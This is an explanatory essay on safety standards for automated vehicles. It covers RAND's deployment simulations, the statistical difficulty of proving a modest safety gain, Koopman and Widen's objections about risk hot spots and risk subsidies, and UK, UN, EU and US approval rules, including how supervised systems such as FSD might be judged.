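A test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in 2018. In summer 2019, the division asked RAND how companies could establish that a vehicle was acceptably safe, and which approaches appealed to which groups. For *Safe Enough* (2020), RAND consulted people in industry, government and safety organisations, and surveyed the public. In *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Blumenthal sorted the approaches into measurement, processes and thresholds. She called measurement the "gold standard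 but elusive", and noted that developers know far more than anyone else about their own cars.

Different groups have reason to favour different approaches. Waymo can offer measurements because it has driven 271 million miles, while a newcomer can offer little except a careful process. A threshold such as "twice as safe" is easy for the public to understand, but somebody still has to measure whether a car meets it. Participants in the British workshops preferred an outside audit to any of the other evidence, which suggests they cared most about who did the checking.

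### The argument for not waiting

If driverless cars will eventually be very safe, a strict standard could lead to more road deaths by delaying them. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known version of this argument. RAND simulated road deaths under policies that allow automated cars once they are moderately safer than human drivers and policies that wait until they are nearly perfect. Groves gives the thresholds as 10%, 75% and 90% better than the average driver.

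Waiting for large safety gains did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves tested. At worst, it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting and deploying earlier resulted in about the same number of deaths only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

A simplified example shows how the numbers get so large. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and automated cars immediately take over half of all driving. They start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily with road experience until they are 90% safer after ten years. Over the decade they are 50% safer on average, so they save 10,000 lives a year, or 100,000 in total. A government that waits until the cars are 90% safer before allowing them saves none of these lives. If reaching that level without road experience takes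 20 years instead of ten, the delay leads to another 180,000 deaths.

The case for early deployment can hold even if the first cars are somewhat less safe than expected. If they start out 10% more dangerous than human drivers but become 90% safer than human drivers in ten years, they cause about 1,000 additional deaths in the first year and save about 80,000 lives over the decade. If they never improve, they cause 2,000 additional deaths every year until somebody removes them from the road. The case therefore depends heavily on whether the cars improve through use, and on whether a regulator can stop them if they don't.

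Koopman and Widen object that the people who bear the early risk are not necessarily the ones who benefit, and describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. A pedestrian killed in the first year gains nothing from better software in the tenth. The objection is serious if the first automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but weaker if they are already safer, because delay leaves people exposed to human drivers, which is also a risk they didn't choose.

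They also argue that good statistics don't excuse negligent driving. As they put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone, they think the law should judge the car as it would a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible. That is a good rule for assigning blame after a crash, but it doesn't mean the cars should stay off the road, since a company can be liable for its mistakes even if its cars save lives overall.

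The most damaging practical objection is that nobody could tell whether a new car was 10% safer. Human driving results in 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that was 10% safer would have to drive about 29 billion miles, with about 310 deaths, before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was better at all. Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance. Injury crashes are more common, so comparing them would take fewer miles, but they may not predict deaths accurately. A faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could also affect thousands of cars at once, and past averages would not reveal that risk.

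A car five times as safe as human drivers is much easier to recognise, and about half a billion miles of driving would probably be enough to show that it is that safe. This is a practical reason to ask for a large safety margin at first, even for someone who agrees with Kalra and Groves that any improvement is worth having.

### Why one number may not settle it

Koopman asks readers to imagine that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public would reject the cars despite the drop in deaths. He calls such concentrations of harm *risk hot spots*.

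The example is deliberately extreme, because if all the deaths had the same cause, engineers would have an obvious fault to fix. But it shows what a total can hide, and less extreme cases are plausible, such as cars that protect their passengers better but hit more pedestrians.

Koopman therefore proposes several minimum requirements. The cars must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones and must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. They must avoid crashes at least as well as a competent commercial driver would, follow the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and have no known defects that would justify a recall. A car that fails any one of these requirements isn't acceptable, however well it does on the others.

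Under these requirements, a car that saved hundreds of drivers but slightly increased the danger to cyclists would fail, and drivers it could have saved would die. Small numbers can also mislead, as IIHS's early figure for Waymo and cyclists did. If a regulator checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even if the car is equally safe for everyone.

Even several numbers are not enough to decide which risks are worth taking or who should take them. People in a village with no buses may accept more risk from a driverless minibus than from a luxury car that lets its owner watch films. They may also want to know who profits from the vehicle and who is responsible for its errors. Engineers can estimate the danger in each case, but deciding whether to accept it is partly political, and the people exposed to the danger have a reasonable claim to take part in the decision.

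### The law in late 2026

In Britain, the government decides. The Automated Vehicles Act, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The consultation on the draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. When that consultation opened, the government had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

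A planned UN regulation on automated driving systems uses much the same standard. It would require the systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It would also require a safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. The UN had not adopted it by June 2026, and *Automated vehicles* gives early 2027 as the expected start date if it is adopted. An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping and at first applied to slow motorway traffic.

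The EU requires approval before a vehicle can be sold. Independent testers examine the vehicle for the manufacturer, and a national authority then issues a certificate. The EU has had specific rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first allowed approval only in small numbers.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators don't approve them before sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen noted in early 2024 that some federal safety standards still assumed a driver's seat and a steering wheel, so companies were lobbying for more exemptions. That is why NHTSA's questions about how Tesla certified the Cybercab matter. States can add their own rules, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

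The American system lets companies start sooner and gather evidence on real roads. The price is that other road users may discover the faults.

### Which standard suits a supervised car?

Most of these rules don't apply to FSD when an owner is supervising it. The British test covers only vehicles that nobody has to monitor, and UL 4600 is also written for vehicles with no human supervisor. In Europe, Level 2 systems fall under UN Regulation 171, which requires the car to monitor the driver. None of these sets a maximum crash rate for a supervised car.

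Other road users' safety depends on how safely the car and its driver perform together. Comparing their combined performance with that of the average driver can hide what Koopman and Widen call a *risk subsidy*. For example, a new car may have automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and a Level 2 system, which causes a few. The car then looks safer than older cars, although it would be even safer with the Level 2 system switched off.

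| Illustrative figures | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All cars on the road | 2.0 |
| New car with emergency braking, driven manually | 1.4 |
| The same car with the Level 2 system on | 1.6 |

The maker could claim a 20% improvement over other cars, but a driver who switches the system on has 14% more crashes than one who doesn't. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that, after adjustment, the crash rate was 11% higher with an early automation feature on than with it off. Goodall had little data, and the result can't be applied to today's software, but it shows that a risk subsidy is a realistic possibility.

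A fairer standard would be that similar drivers, in the same model of car and on the same roads, crash no more often with the system on than off. Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars comes closer to this than its claims about the national average, though drivers still choose when to use FSD.

Testing only the software against the careful and competent standard could be misleading. A car that makes fewer errors would do better in the test, but it could still crash more on the road if its drivers had stopped watching. Tests would need to include ordinary owners, preferably ones who had used the car for months.

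American regulators used the "no unreasonable risk" standard to judge the car and driver together in the 2023 Autopilot recall. This makes it the existing standard that best fits a supervised car, but regulators usually apply it only after complaints or crashes.

A safety case could address the problem before sale by requiring the company to argue that ordinary drivers will notice its software's critical errors and correct them in time. The company would need to show how often the software makes such errors and what share of them drivers miss, including drivers who have gone months without seeing one. In the test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, which suggests that drivers' reliability would be the hardest part to prove.
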